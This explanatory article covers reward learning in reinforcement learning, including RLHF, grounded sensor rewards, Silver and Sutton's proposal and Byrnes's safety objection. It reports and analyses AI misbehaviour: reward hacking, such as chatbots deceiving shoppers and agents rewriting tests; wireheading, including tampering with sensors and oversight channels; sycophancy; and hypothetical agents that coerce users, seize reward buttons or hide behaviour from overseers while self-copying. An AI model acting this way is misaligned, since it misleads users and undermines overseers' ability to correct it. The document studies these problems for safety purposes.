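# Learning rewards from sensors, software interaction and self-generated signals

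## Reward, and where it comes from

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number, called the reward, that scores the result. Training then changes the agent slightly so that actions that came before a high reward become more likely. The aim is for the agent to collect as much reward as it can.

In chess, the rules define the reward as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Most useful tasks, such as writing a helpful reply or folding a shirt well, have no such rule, so developers have to build the reward from something they can measure. For chatbots, they have usually used a preference dataset, a fixed collection of paired replies in which people marked the better one. The reward can also come from what happens after the agent acts (a sensor reading, an error message, a user's complaint) or from the agent's own outputs.

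### The learning loop

At each step, a learning thermostat observes the state of the room, chooses an action (heater on or off) and receives a reward, say 1 if the room is within a degree of 20°C and 0 if not. The program that assigns the reward is the reward function. The thermostat's rule for choosing an action is its policy. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and learning consists of adjusting its parameters, the many numbers its behaviour depends on. The loop then repeats with the new policy.

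A chatbot goes through the same loop. The state is the user's prompt, the action is the reply, and the reward arrives when the reply is complete.

The usual way to get from a reward to a change in the parameters is the policy gradient. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, gives the simplest version as a product of three things:

change in parameters = learning rate × (reward − baseline) × direction

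The learning rate sets the size of the step. The baseline is the reward the agent would probably have received anyway, often its average reward. The direction is the change in the parameters that would make the action just taken more likely.

Suppose the thermostat has a single parameter, θ, and on a cold morning it turns the heater on with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), which is 50 percent at θ = 0. It turns the heater on, the room warms up, and the reward is 1, which is 0.5 above its average reward so far of 0.5. For this policy, the direction for turning the heater on is one minus the probability of doing so, again 0.5. With a learning rate of 1, θ rises by 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the chance of heating on the next cold morning rises from 50 to 56 percent. A second success, with the same baseline, raises it to about 62 percent. If the first reward had been 0, the chance would have dropped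 to 44 percent. If the average reward had already been 1, another reward of 1 would have changed nothing.

This calculation does not include what caused the reward. If the room warmed up because the sun came out, the calculation still credits the heater, and such errors average out only over many repetitions.

A reward function and a value function both assign a number to a situation, but the reward function scores what has just happened, while the value function is a learned forecast of how much reward will follow. If the thermostat starts the heater at five in the morning, it may receive a reward of 0 for two steps while the room is still cold, and then 1. Agents usually discount later rewards. At a discount of 0.9 per step, these rewards add up to 0 + 0 + 0.81, so a good value function gives the cold room at five o'clock a value of 0.81, even though the immediate reward is 0. Many algorithms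 use this forecast as the baseline in the formula above. A poor baseline makes learning noisier and slower, whereas a poor reward function trains the agent to do the wrong thing.

### Fitting a reward model to a preference dataset

When no rule can score a reply, developers can train a second neural network, a reward model, to do it. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

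People see a prompt with two replies and pick the one they prefer. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score. As Lambert explains, the standard training method assumes that the chance of a person preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If the network scores A at 2 and B at 1, it predicts that people will choose A 73 percent of the time. If the rater chose A, the penalty is 0.31 (the negative natural logarithm of 0.73). If the rater chose B, the penalty is 1.31, and training adjusts the parameters more strongly to raise B's score relative to A's. A reply's score is meaningful only in comparison with another reply's, so adding 100 to every score would not change any prediction.

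The chatbot then writes replies, the finished reward model scores them, and the policy gradient adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the score, which grows as the chatbot's replies drift away from those of a frozen copy made before training began. They do this because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to what people voted on.

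### What a fixed archive leaves out

That last difficulty gets worse as training succeeds. The archive contains replies that an earlier model wrote, and the chatbot soon produces replies that were rare in the archive or missing from it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) points out that a good fit to the old replies does not guarantee a good fit to the new ones. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes synthetic experiments that used a larger reward model's score as a substitute for true quality. The score that the chatbot was trained on kept rising after the larger model's score had begun to fall.

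Developers can update the archive by gathering new comparisons. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that collecting data closer to the current policy's replies reduces the mismatch, and *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes workflows that repeatedly retrain the reward model. But each update requires more human labour, and the new comparisons are still opinions about text.

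They are also opinions that people give before the text has had any consequences. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters with a shopping chatbot that could see a table of product features hidden from the customer. In one version, simulated customers rated each conversation as soon as it ended. Their satisfaction rose steadily during training, while the actual usefulness of the advice fell below zero on a scale where −1 means buying a product that lacks the required feature and 0 means buying nothing.

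The researchers then had 200 people use chatbots trained either this way or with an alternative method. People who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings gave it 3.74 out of 5 straight after the conversation, but 2.65 once they learned whether the product met their needs. The regret rate, based on whether buyers wanted to return the item, was 64 percent. The other chatbot, trained with raters who saw a simulated outcome before judging, scored 3.69 at first and 3.71 afterwards, with a regret rate of 23 percent. The shoppers had no one else to ask and no way to check what they were told, which is about as favourable as conditions can be for a misleading chatbot. The experiment therefore establishes the mechanism, but not how strong its effect is when users can look things up.

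Preference data can also penalise good ideas that look bad. Suppose an agent writes a strange-looking program that runs twice as fast as the conventional one. A rater may well prefer the familiar code, and the reward model would then learn to score the strange program lower. A reward based on measured running time would score it higher. David Silver and Richard Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that relying on human prejudgement usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on what an agent can achieve. They call instead for grounded signals, which measure the effects of an agent's actions. The ceiling is probably higher than that phrase suggests, because people can often recognise a better answer than any they could write. Ratings can therefore train a model to do somewhat better than its raters, but they become less reliable when raters can no longer tell which answer is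 better.

### Four places to look for a signal

Physical sensors are the most literal source of grounded signals. A robot has cameras and joint sensors, and after it tries to fold a shirt, the cameras can capture an image of the result. Somebody must then write a program or train a network to convert the pixels into a numerical reward that represents an outcome such as "folded" or "80 percent done". Most of the difficulty in robot rewards is in this conversion.

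This step is easier when software returns text. A terminal command returns output or an error message, and a test suite passes or fails. When a program can do the checking, the result is a verifiable reward. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) write in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that one advantage of these rewards is avoiding the cost and noise of human ratings. Verifiable rewards require a known answer or an exact specification, and many tasks have neither.

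Success is harder to check in graphical software. An agent that books a flight through a website leaves a final screen but no test suite to check it with. Developers often give such evidence to a judge model, a language or vision model instructed to read and score it. Researchers disagree somewhat about how good these judges are. Lambert finds that they tend to score lower than purpose-built reward models on reward-model benchmarks. Liu and colleagues report that in some reasoning tasks, models that write out a judgment typically beat those that only output a score, when both start from the same base model. The results may well depend on the task, and a judge that is reliable on algebra could still misread a booking page.

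Users produce signals without being asked when they accept or delete a suggested edit, rephrase a question, complain, or press a thumbs-up button. Some of these signals are much better grounded than others. A programmer who runs the agent's code and comes back with an error is reporting what happened when the code ran. A thumbs-up from someone who only skimmed the answer is the same kind of snap judgment that fills a preference dataset, except that it concerns the current model.

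The last source of reward is the agent itself. Developers can reward a model for being confident, for agreeing with the majority of its own answers to the same question, or for earning a high grade from a copy of itself. These rewards require little beyond computing time and need no answer key, but nothing outside the model checks them. An agent can also set its own tasks while an ordinary program checks the solutions, in which case the reward comes from the program.

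In work on all four sources, "learning a reward" can mean two different things. In one, developers fit a reward model to the incoming signals, for instance by training a network to predict from a conversation whether the user will be satisfied, and the agent then trains on the predictions. In the other, the signal itself is the reward, as when a passed test gives a reward of 1. A fitted model can be wrong in situations its training data didn't cover. A direct signal avoids that problem, but it is only as good as the measurement's match to the goal. Each case below is labeled *fitted* or *direct*. The label is also *direct* when a ready-made judge model reads the evidence without being trained on the incoming signals, although the judge makes errors of its own.

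### When the reward arrives, and for whose behaviour

A coding agent may take forty steps to repair a bug, such as opening files, searching, editing and running the tests. An outcome reward gives the agent one number at the end, while a process reward gives it a number for each step.

Outcome rewards are easier to produce than rewards for individual steps, and often more trustworthy, because it is easier to tell whether a bug is gone than whether a particular search was sensible. But an outcome reward is a single number for the whole attempt. Lambert notes that the simpler algorithms give every token (a word or piece of a word) in the attempt the same credit. If an agent takes 39 good steps and then a last one that ruins the attempt, all 40 become less likely. Good steps appear more often in successful attempts, so training eventually favors them, but this takes thousands of attempts.

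Process rewards often help in choosing the best of several finished solutions. In training, however, Liu and colleagues find that outcome rewards can work better and that process reward models can suffer from severe reward hacking, possibly because there are too few step-by-step labels to make them accurate. The meaning of a step's score is also ambiguous. It can measure whether the step is correct in itself, or estimate how likely the attempt is to succeed from that point. A correct step in an approach that is unlikely to succeed would score well on the first measure and badly on the second.

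The version of the agent that produced the data also matters. On-policy data comes from the version now in training. The policy gradient needs such data because it adjusts the probabilities of actions that the current policy takes. Reusing stored data reduces the need for new attempts, which is particularly useful for a robot because each attempt takes time and wears out parts, but stored data reflects the behaviour of an older version of the agent.

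Some algorithms correct for the difference by reweighting. If the old policy chose an action 10 percent of the time and the new one chooses it 15 percent of the time, each stored example of that action is given a weight of 1.5. The correction becomes unstable as the two policies drift apart. PPO, a widely used algorithm, therefore limits how much the policy can gain from moving the ratio of new to old probability far from 1. In practice, an agent that learns from its users has to use their feedback soon, because last month's complaints were about an earlier version of the model.

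### Reward hacking and wireheading

Every reward described so far stands in for something else that the developers want. Reward hacking is raising the reward in a way that does not serve that purpose. For example, when a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, the shopping chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of the products had it, though neither did. The claim pleased the customer at the moment of rating, and the training used only that rating.

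Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, attribute reward hacking to compression. They argue that any reward reduces a goal with many parts to one number, so some bad behaviour must score the same as good behaviour, and training then favours the bad behaviour wherever it is easier to produce. They apply this to human raters, AI judges and checks run by programs. The explanation seems right, but it does not imply that these sources are equally risky. A chatbot can raise its score with a rater through flattery, which has no effect on a unit test, though it can still pass the test with code that returns the expected answers for the tested inputs and fails on all others.

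Wireheading is the special case in which the agent takes control of the measurement instead of doing the task. The name refers to experiments in which animals could stimulate their own brains through an implanted wire. Suppose the learning thermostat can also switch on a lamp beside its temperature sensor. With the lamp on, the sensor reads 20°C and the reward is 1, but the room stays cold. A few accidental successes are enough for the policy gradient to train the agent to use the lamp regularly, without any planning. The coding agent can do the same by rewriting the test file so that every test passes. Wang and colleagues list this alongside tampering with logs and with the channels through which overseers observe the agent.

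Locking a test file or putting a sensor out of reach stops a model from tampering with that file or sensor. But a model that grades its own work can already influence its reward, and there is a proof that wireheading can be the optimal policy for such models.

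## Silver and Sutton's proposal to build rewards from measurements of the world

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton ask how far rewards can come from measurements of the world. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning and received the 2024 Turing Award. Their essay, a preprint of a book chapter, appeared in April 2025. It contains no experiments, and its section on rewards is little more than a page long. That section is about how one general-purpose agent could get a suitable reward for whatever its user wants, a problem that the builders of a single robot or coding tool can ignore.

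### Many signals, and a network to combine them

Silver and Sutton arrive at the question through their reading of AI's recent history. In what they call the era of simulation, agents mastered chess, Go and StarCraft by trial and error, in closed worlds with an exact definition of winning. In the era of human data, language models learned from human text and ratings. They were far more general than the earlier agents but could not discover knowledge for themselves as those agents had. Silver and Sutton want to combine the two strengths. Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with software that checks proofs.

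Silver and Sutton propose that agents learn from the many quantities that can be measured in the world, including costs, error rates, exam results, sales and energy consumption. These measurements could provide rewards for goals such as getting fit, which lack the ready-made checker that mathematics has. A health assistant could use resting heart rate, sleep and activity levels. An agent looking for stronger materials could use the tensile strength that a simulator calculates, although that signal is grounded only to the extent that the simulator is accurate. People's reports can also serve as rewards if people give them after experiencing the consequences. Someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, whereas an expert reading the recipe can only predict it.

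Silver and Sutton mention an argument that even one such signal, pursued well enough, might produce broad intelligence, because a simple goal in a complex world can require many skills. But an agent built to maximise exam results would not help someone who wants to sleep better. They therefore suggest using a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs the reward as a single number. If the user asks to get fitter, the number might depend on heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken. If the user wants to learn Spanish, it might be their Spanish exam result.

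The user's feedback, such as a report of satisfaction, then fine-tunes the network. Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation. At the top level, the system adjusts the reward function to improve the user's feedback. At the lower level, the agent learns to increase the reward, which it can do continuously without asking anyone. A small amount of human data could therefore direct a large amount of learning. On a Google DeepMind podcast that month, Silver described a system that starts with resting heart rate and adds anxiety once the user says it matters too. The reward is *fitted* because the network learns from feedback, even though its inputs are direct measurements.

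### A fitness assistant with three sensors

The essay gives no formula. The simplest version would be a weighted sum, and some invented numbers show how it could work. Suppose a user normally walks 6,000 steps a day, sleeps seven hours a night and has a resting heart rate of 70 beats per minute. The reward for each week is:

reward = a × (extra steps per day, in thousands) + b × (extra hours of sleep per night) + c × (fall in resting heart rate, in beats per minute)

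The network starts with weights of a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0.5. In one week, the assistant recommends long walks late in the evening. The user walks 12,000 steps a day but sleeps only five and a half hours a night, and their heart rate rises to 72. In another week, the assistant recommends a walk at lunchtime. The user walks 8,000 steps a day and sleeps seven and a half hours a night, and their heart rate is 69.

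| Plan | Extra steps (thousands) | Extra sleep (hours) | Fall in heart rate | Reward at first | Reward after the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late-evening walks | 6 | −1.5 | −2 | 3.5 | −0.7 |
| Lunchtime walks | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 3.0 | 2.1 |

The evening plan scores 6 − 1.5 − 1 = 3.5, so training pushes the assistant towards a plan that is wearing the user out, and the user complains of exhaustion. A simple rule for the top level is to subtract a tenth of each reading from its weight, which lowers the score of the week that drew the complaint. The weight on steps falls from 1 to 0.4, while the weights on sleep and heart rate rise from 1 to 1.15 and from 0.5 to 0.7. Lunchtime walks now score higher, so training pushes the assistant towards them instead. The user did not have to know that lack of sleep was the problem.

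The rule is crude because it would make the same change if the exhaustion came from a cold. It also depends on the user noticing that something is wrong, and someone who is slowly damaging a knee may feel fine for months. Users may give feedback too soon as well. The shoppers in the experiment by Liang and colleagues were satisfied with a misleading chatbot until they learned what they had bought. Silver and Sutton suggest using satisfaction as feedback but don't require the user to wait for the consequences before giving it, so their top level could bring back the snap judgments that grounded signals were supposed to replace.

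### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who has spent years researching how to make reinforcement learning agents safe, published a long reply the same month, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025). He agrees that powerful future systems will probably learn mainly from experience, but rejects the claim that the proposed rewards could steer them reliably.

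If "steps taken" means steps registered by a tracker, an agent can increase its reward by taking the user's tracker and attaching it to a paint shaker. It can lengthen sleep by drugging the user. An agent rewarded for a Spanish exam in five years could bribe or threaten the examiner, or steal money now in case it proves useful later. Suppose the shaken tracker logs 40,000 steps a day while separate devices show normal sleep and heart rate. Even with the reduced weight on steps, the agent's reward for that week is 0.4 × 34 = 13.6, more than six times the reward for the lunchtime walks.

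Much of this applies to present systems. An agent can find a trick by accident and repeat it because the reward was high, as the thermostat did with its lamp. It needs some action that affects the sensor. An assistant that can only send messages cannot operate a paint shaker, but it might learn to recommend wearing the tracker on whichever wrist registers more steps. Bribery and forced exercise, however, require an agent that can act in the world for long periods with few restraints.

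Byrnes then asks whether bi-level optimisation would help. On this reading of the essay, the user has two buttons, "good" and "bad", and a small learning system uses the presses to set the weights on, say, a hundred measurements. Byrnes calls the set of possible combinations a "100-dimensional snake pit" and argues that choosing among them achieves nothing if an agent would behave badly when maximising any of them.

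The fitness assistant is a small example of this difficulty. The lunchtime walks would earn more reward than the paint shaker only if the weight on steps fell below 0.04, and the assistant would then have little reason to encourage walking. If the user complained about the shaker, the rule used above would overshoot and change the weight from 0.4 to −3, which would reward the assistant for reducing the user's steps. No choice of three weights can make steps count only when somebody walked them.

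A weighted sum is the least favourable version of the proposal, however. Silver and Sutton describe a neural network that takes in all of the agent's interaction with its surroundings, and such a network could learn that 40,000 steps with no change in heart rate are suspicious. Byrnes is unsure what they have in mind, but argues in a footnote that a second learning algorithm may change how the agent games the reward but will not stop it. This is plausible for a very capable agent, because the network learns from faults that users have already reported, while the agent can exploit any they have missed. But Byrnes supports the general claim by offering to explain how to game any reward function that someone proposes, which is not a proof. With a weaker agent, developers may only need to make cheating harder than the task.

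### Feedback that the agent can influence

On the podcast, Silver illustrated a further safeguard with the thought experiment of a machine that covers the world with paperclips because somebody asked for as many as possible. Silver suggested that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would understand people's "distress signals and their happiness signals" and switch to a different combination of measurements as soon as the paperclips caused distress. Silver did not claim to have the answers and said that an enormous amount of research remained.

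Byrnes responds that distress signals are also measurements. An agent rewarded for reducing them could force people to give positive feedback, or could alter the people. The same problem affects Silver and Sutton's suggestion, in a footnote to their essay, that grounded human feedback be viewed as the agent's single overall objective. One commenter on Byrnes's post found these examples unrealistic because an agent that coerced people early in training would receive negative feedback and learn from it. Byrnes compared this to chess, where a program soon learns that losing its queen is bad, but a strong program still finds the occasional position in which giving up the queen wins.

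An agent can learn to influence the person giving it feedback, and this is already a practical problem. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 after training that included users' thumbs-up ratings had helped to make it sycophantic. Coercion is still a prediction, and would take much more capability than flattery and far more than any fitness app has.

### Plans that outrun the correction

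Byrnes adds that an agent may end up pursuing something other than its reward, because an agent that plans ahead has to judge its plans before any reward arrives. It judges them with its value function, a learned forecast of future reward, which can be wrong about kinds of plans the agent has never tried.

Byrnes's clearest example is that many people refuse to try an addictive drug because the prospect seems bad to them, even though the drug would strongly trigger their brain's reward system. Some people with an addiction even take medication that blocks the drug's pleasant effects, which amounts to editing their own reward function. This is admirable in a person, but it suggests that an artificial agent might also act against its reward function or change it, which would be a problem for a programmer who relies on that function to control the agent.

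In the comments, Byrnes says that an agent that learns continuously would correct most errors of this kind, because it would try the plan, receive a disappointing reward and revise its forecast. The exceptions are errors about actions that cannot be undone, such as the agent copying itself to another computer, and about situations that the agent avoids and therefore never learns about. Silver and Sutton call for agents that plan by predicting the consequences of their actions, and these agents would use a value function to compare plans. Many current language models use a value function only during training, if at all, so this part of the objection applies to them less directly.

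Developers already deal with misbehaving agents using what Byrnes calls "the usual agent debugging loop". They train the agent, watch what it does, switch it off if they dislike the result, change something and try again. In a well-known case, an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners collected points by spinning in circles while on fire instead of finishing the race. A developer who sees this can change how the game awards points. Byrnes expects the loop to keep working for quite a while, but it fails once an agent plans well enough to treat the developers' intervention as another obstacle. Such an agent might behave well under observation while making copies of itself.

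Deliberate concealment of that sort needs great capability, but a weaker version of the problem can arise without it, even if the assistant doesn't understand its own training. The fitness assistant's evening walks earn a reward of 3.5 a week as long as the user never complains, while the best plan available after a complaint earns 2.1. If training adds up rewards over many weeks, it will favour messages that prevent complaints, such as assurances that exhaustion is a sign of progress. Developers who anticipated this could remove the incentive by rescaling the rewards after each change of weights. The long-term learning that creates the incentive is a large part of what Silver and Sutton want, since their ideal agent pursues goals over months or years.

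Silver and Sutton count correction among the safety benefits of their approach. They write that developers can often correct a misaligned reward function "incrementally" by trial and error, before paperclip production consumes the Earth's resources, though there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They concede that agents working alone for long periods leave people fewer chances to intervene, and that systems which stop reasoning in human terms may be harder to interpret. But they also note that physical experiments take time, which may slow AI's self-improvement. Their argument for correction is sound for agents that don't interfere with the process, but the essay gives developers no way to identify agents that do, which are the subject of Byrnes's objection.

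### Imitation as a source of decent behaviour

Byrnes's most alarming conclusion is that these agents would not care whether people live or die, and would cooperate only while it benefited them. This conclusion depends on how the agents learned. Most people, Byrnes argues, have innate social drives that make kindness and fitting in rewarding for their own sake. Language models get something similar from human habits, which they pick up because they are first trained to predict human text and then produce text in the same way. Byrnes therefore accepts the friendly behaviour of current chatbots as some evidence of what they are like.

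An agent trained from scratch by reinforcement learning has neither source. Suppose it watches a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream, and learns what he wants and what queuing leads to. It still won't care whether he gets the ice cream unless its reward function makes it care. It can become very good at predicting people and still treat them only as parts of the environment.

This step in the objection depends more than the others on the assumption that training is almost entirely reinforcement learning. Current language models are trained first by imitation and then with growing amounts of reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming. Byrnes attributed "small-but-increasing amounts of sociopathic behavior" in the models of early 2025 to this second stage. If developers keep the imitation stage, the forecast of complete indifference is much weaker, but the arguments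 about sensors and feedback are just as strong.

### Whether the market would fix it

One commenter under Byrnes's post suggested that agents of this kind might not become highly capable until developers solved reward hacking, because it also prevents useful products. AlphaZero could reach superhuman play because a board game offers almost nothing to hack, but research and programming offer much more. The commenter imagined a million AI researchers producing convincing but wrong papers and software that passes its tests but doesn't work. Progress would stall until somebody found a real solution, which might also help with safety.

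This point has some merit. A company loses customers if its coding agent cheats, and the makers of the coding assistant Cursor treat reward hacks as bug reports. But a company has this incentive to fix a hack only when the hack makes the product visibly worse.

Byrnes illustrates that point with a bank account. An owner gives an AI $100,000 and promises to press a reward button if the owner can later withdraw $1 billion. The owner waits a year after the withdrawal before pressing the button, and uses the time to check for lawbreaking. An agent able to learn from such rare rewards would have a strong incentive to earn the money without getting caught cheating, so the owner would have a profitable product. But the arrangement would not stop the agent from seizing the button once it could. Byrnes adds that the arrangement also works badly for AI safety research, because an agent rewarded for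 convincing people can succeed with a wrong argument.

The commenter agreed that this would be dangerous if the security around the button failed, but thought that checking a solution is usually much easier than finding one. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether this is true. Commercial pressure should reduce reward hacking where buyers can check results, but it gives little protection where the results look good and the harm is hidden or comes later. Another commenter expected patches to work in every case developers test, but to fail in some more extreme case they haven't tested.

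### Sutton on arbitrary rewards

Sutton replied to Byrnes on X within a day and later publicly discussed several of the underlying questions. In the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel asked him what the reward function of a general learning agent would be. Sutton answered, "The reward function is arbitrary." He said that in chess it is winning, for a squirrel it may have to do with nuts, and for animals in general it is avoiding pain and gaining pleasure. He would also include a component for understanding the environment better.

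Sutton was more specific about how an agent could learn from a reward that arrives very late. Someone building a company may wait ten years for the payoff, but each sign of progress raises their forecast of success, and that rise reinforces whatever they have just done. Chess programs learn in the same way from capturing a piece, long before the game ends. A distant grounded signal could therefore guide everyday behaviour, but this relies heavily on the learned forecast, which is what Byrnes's concern about untested plans is about.

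Patel suggested that people should give AI systems something like the good upbringing they try to give children. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values that everyone could agree on, and emphasised instead that change should be voluntary. Sutton thinks power will inevitably pass to AI or to people enhanced by it, and that the outcome could be good or bad. The Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) quotes Sutton telling a conference in September 2025 that certain organisations and people stoke fear of AI and benefit from it.

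These remarks do not answer the technical objection. People who disagree about universal values can still agree that a fitness assistant should not drug its user, and Byrnes asks how to write even that rule into a reward. If the learning algorithm really does accept any reward function, it will not add the rule when the reward function omits it.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

One constructive answer is older than the essay. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that an agent should treat the reward its designer wrote as a clue to what the designer wanted. They assume that designers write rewards that work well in the situations they have in mind. If the true goal is w, the probability that a designer writes a particular reward is proportional to

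e^(β × quality of the resulting behaviour, judged by w, in the training situations)

where β is larger for a more careful designer. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, then gives the probability of each possible goal in light of the reward that the designer actually wrote.

In their example, a robot crosses a landscape. The designer considered grass and dirt when writing the reward, but not lava. The reward therefore provides no information about whether lava is harmless or disastrous, and a robot that reasons in this way remains uncertain. If it also plans cautiously, it goes around the lava.

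The designer of the fitness assistant presumably imagined people wearing their trackers. "Steps logged" and "steps walked" always agree in that setting, so the written reward is equally good evidence for both goals. The paint shaker is worth 13.6 if the goal is logged steps and 0 if it is walking, while the lunchtime walks are worth about 2.1 either way. An agent that chooses the option with the best worst case picks the walks. But an agent that gives each goal a probability of one half and maximises the average still picks the shaker, which averages 6.8. Avoiding the shaker therefore depends largely on cautious planning, because uncertainty about the goal is not enough by itself.

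The robot that avoids lava will also avoid any harmless new terrain, but Silver and Sutton want agents that find strategies nobody foresaw. Someone must also make sure that the agent considers "steps walked" as a possible goal, and that it can tell from its sensors when the tracker's count might differ from the steps actually walked. That seems manageable for a fitness tracker, but doing the same for "human well-being" would mean solving most of the original problem.

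### Short horizons, with approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, Silver's employer at the time, published a different answer a few months before the essay. Their method is called *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, even those that arrive much later. MONA credits the action only with its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is based on an overseer's judgement of whether the action looks like a sensible step towards the longer-term goal.

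In the fitness example, a message that talks the user out of complaining leads to higher rewards in later weeks. Ordinary training would credit the message with those rewards, but MONA does not, and an overseer who reads the message is unlikely to approve it. In one of the researchers' experiments, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, with a reward for passing its own tests. Ordinary training led it to write tests that were too easy. MONA avoided this because the reward for passing the tests no longer reinforced writing weak ones.

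MONA does not prevent a hack that earns its reward within a single step. If one step lasts a week, the paint shaker still works. MONA also gives up much of what Silver and Sutton hope to gain, because the approval score is the kind of human prejudgement they want to leave behind, and an overseer may reject a good plan because it is unfamiliar. Byrnes finds MONA too limiting and regretfully agrees with Silver and Sutton that very capable AI will probably need long-term goals. Byrnes thinks creative long-term plans that people do not understand are good for capability and bad for safety for the same reason.

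### A field of reward function design

Byrnes has no finished alternative either, but thinks one probably exists, because some people are both highly capable and kind, and something in the human brain's reward function must make kindness rewarding. Nobody yet knows how that part works. Byrnes suspects that the reward depends on what a person is thinking as well as on what they do and what happens afterwards. For instance, believing that someone is suffering can feel bad even when there is nothing to see or hear.

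An artificial version would need to read the agent's plans as they form and base part of the reward on them. A step tracker could then be one input among several, and a plan to attach it to a paint shaker could lower the reward before anyone carried it out. This would move the measurement from the world into the agent, where it could fail in new ways. One commenter suggested that an AI might learn to think in forms the detector misses. Byrnes considers this a real difficulty and points to human parallels such as compassion fatigue, in which people shut others out because feeling for them is too hard.

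In December 2025 Byrnes published a post titled *We need a field of Reward Function Design*. The case for such a field is strong even if one rejects Byrnes's predictions of catastrophe. Reinforcement learning researchers have put great effort into how an agent should maximise a given reward, but Silver and Sutton's sketch leaves much undecided about what the reward should be.

### What the authors are building

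Sutton's current venture is Oak Lab. It shares its name with OaK, a design Sutton presented in 2025 for an agent that learns continually and sets its own subtasks based on what it finds in its experience. The design is more about how an agent learns and plans than about what its main reward should be.

Silver left Google DeepMind and in January 2026 became a director of Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed investment ever made in Europe. By September it had recruited six senior colleagues with the title of cofounder, four of them from Google DeepMind. In *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* (2026),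 Silver describes the mission as "making first contact with superintelligence", and he expects that superintelligence to discover new forms of science, technology, government or economics for itself.

In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, two of the company's investors, describe the planned system as a "superlearner" that acquires all its knowledge from its own experience, with no pre-training. It would therefore skip the training on human text that, according to Byrnes, makes today's chatbots behave decently, and any concern it had for people would have to come from its reward.

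## Robots that learn a reward from their cameras

A robot that folds shirts can measure the world directly, as Silver and Sutton want, but none of its sensors measures how well a shirt is folded. Its joint sensors report joint angles and how far the gripper is open. A touch sensor in the fingers gives much the same reading for a neat hem as for a crumpled sleeve. The cameras capture the difference, but only as hundreds of thousands of pixel values that also change with the shirt, the table and the time of day.

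Engineers can write a reward function by hand for a single task, such as one that tracks a marker on the object. Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) argue in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* that this becomes untenable as the number of tasks grows. Each reward function needs its own rounds of debugging, and even a perfect one needs equipment to measure the quantities it uses.

### A yes-or-no answer from an image

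The simplest learned alternative is a success classifier. Someone collects images of the finished task and of unfinished or failed attempts, then trains a network to tell them apart. The reward is 1 when the network classifies the current image as a success and 0 otherwise. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced HIL-SERL, a system that combined this kind of reward with demonstrations and a person who could take over the controls during practice. HIL-SERL remains a standard baseline, and *ReF-HIL* (2026) compared against it on five real tasks, starting each from 20 successful demonstrations.

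A classifier does not reward partial progress, so a robot that drops the part a millimetre from its slot receives the same 0 as one that never moved. Learning is therefore slow unless demonstrations and corrections make successes common. Each new task also needs its own set of labelled images.

### Rewarding a fall in the steps that remain

Ghasemipour and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a denser signal in data that robot laboratories already have. When a person steers a robot through a task, each recorded image can be labeled automatically with the number of steps left until the person finishes. The researchers trained a three-billion-parameter vision-language model on such recordings, both to copy the person's actions and to predict the steps remaining.

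The prediction is a probability for each possible number of steps, and its average is written d. If the model gives equal chances to 4 steps and 20 steps, d is 12. The reward for an action is the fall in this average:

reward = d(before the action) − d(after the action)

The table below applies the formula to an invented attempt in which a robot pushes a block towards a target and runs out of time after five actions. The last column gives the credit that training assigns to each action, which is the action's own reward plus later rewards, each multiplied by 0.9 for each step of delay, as in the paper.

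| Action | What happens | Predicted steps left | Reward | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | The arm is behind the block | 12 | | |
| 1 | It pushes the block forward | 11 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | It pushes faster | 9 | 2 | −0.5 |
| 3 | It slips, and the block turns away | 16 | −7 | −2.8 |
| 4 | It moves back behind the block | 14 | 2 | 4.7 |
| 5 | It pushes again | 11 | 3 | 3.0 |

The rewards add up to 1, the difference between the first prediction and the last, so the robot cannot build up a large total by repeatedly losing and recovering the block. An action that keeps pace with the demonstrators earns about 1, and a faster one earns more. Action 2 gets negative credit because of the slip that followed it.

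The predictions can be subtler than a hand-written rule. In one simulated attempt to insert a peg into a socket, d rose when the robot dropped the peg and stayed high when it picked the peg up at an angle that made insertion impossible. When the robot dropped the peg again, d fell, because the robot could now pick it up properly. A rule that penalised every drop would have wrongly penalised the second one.

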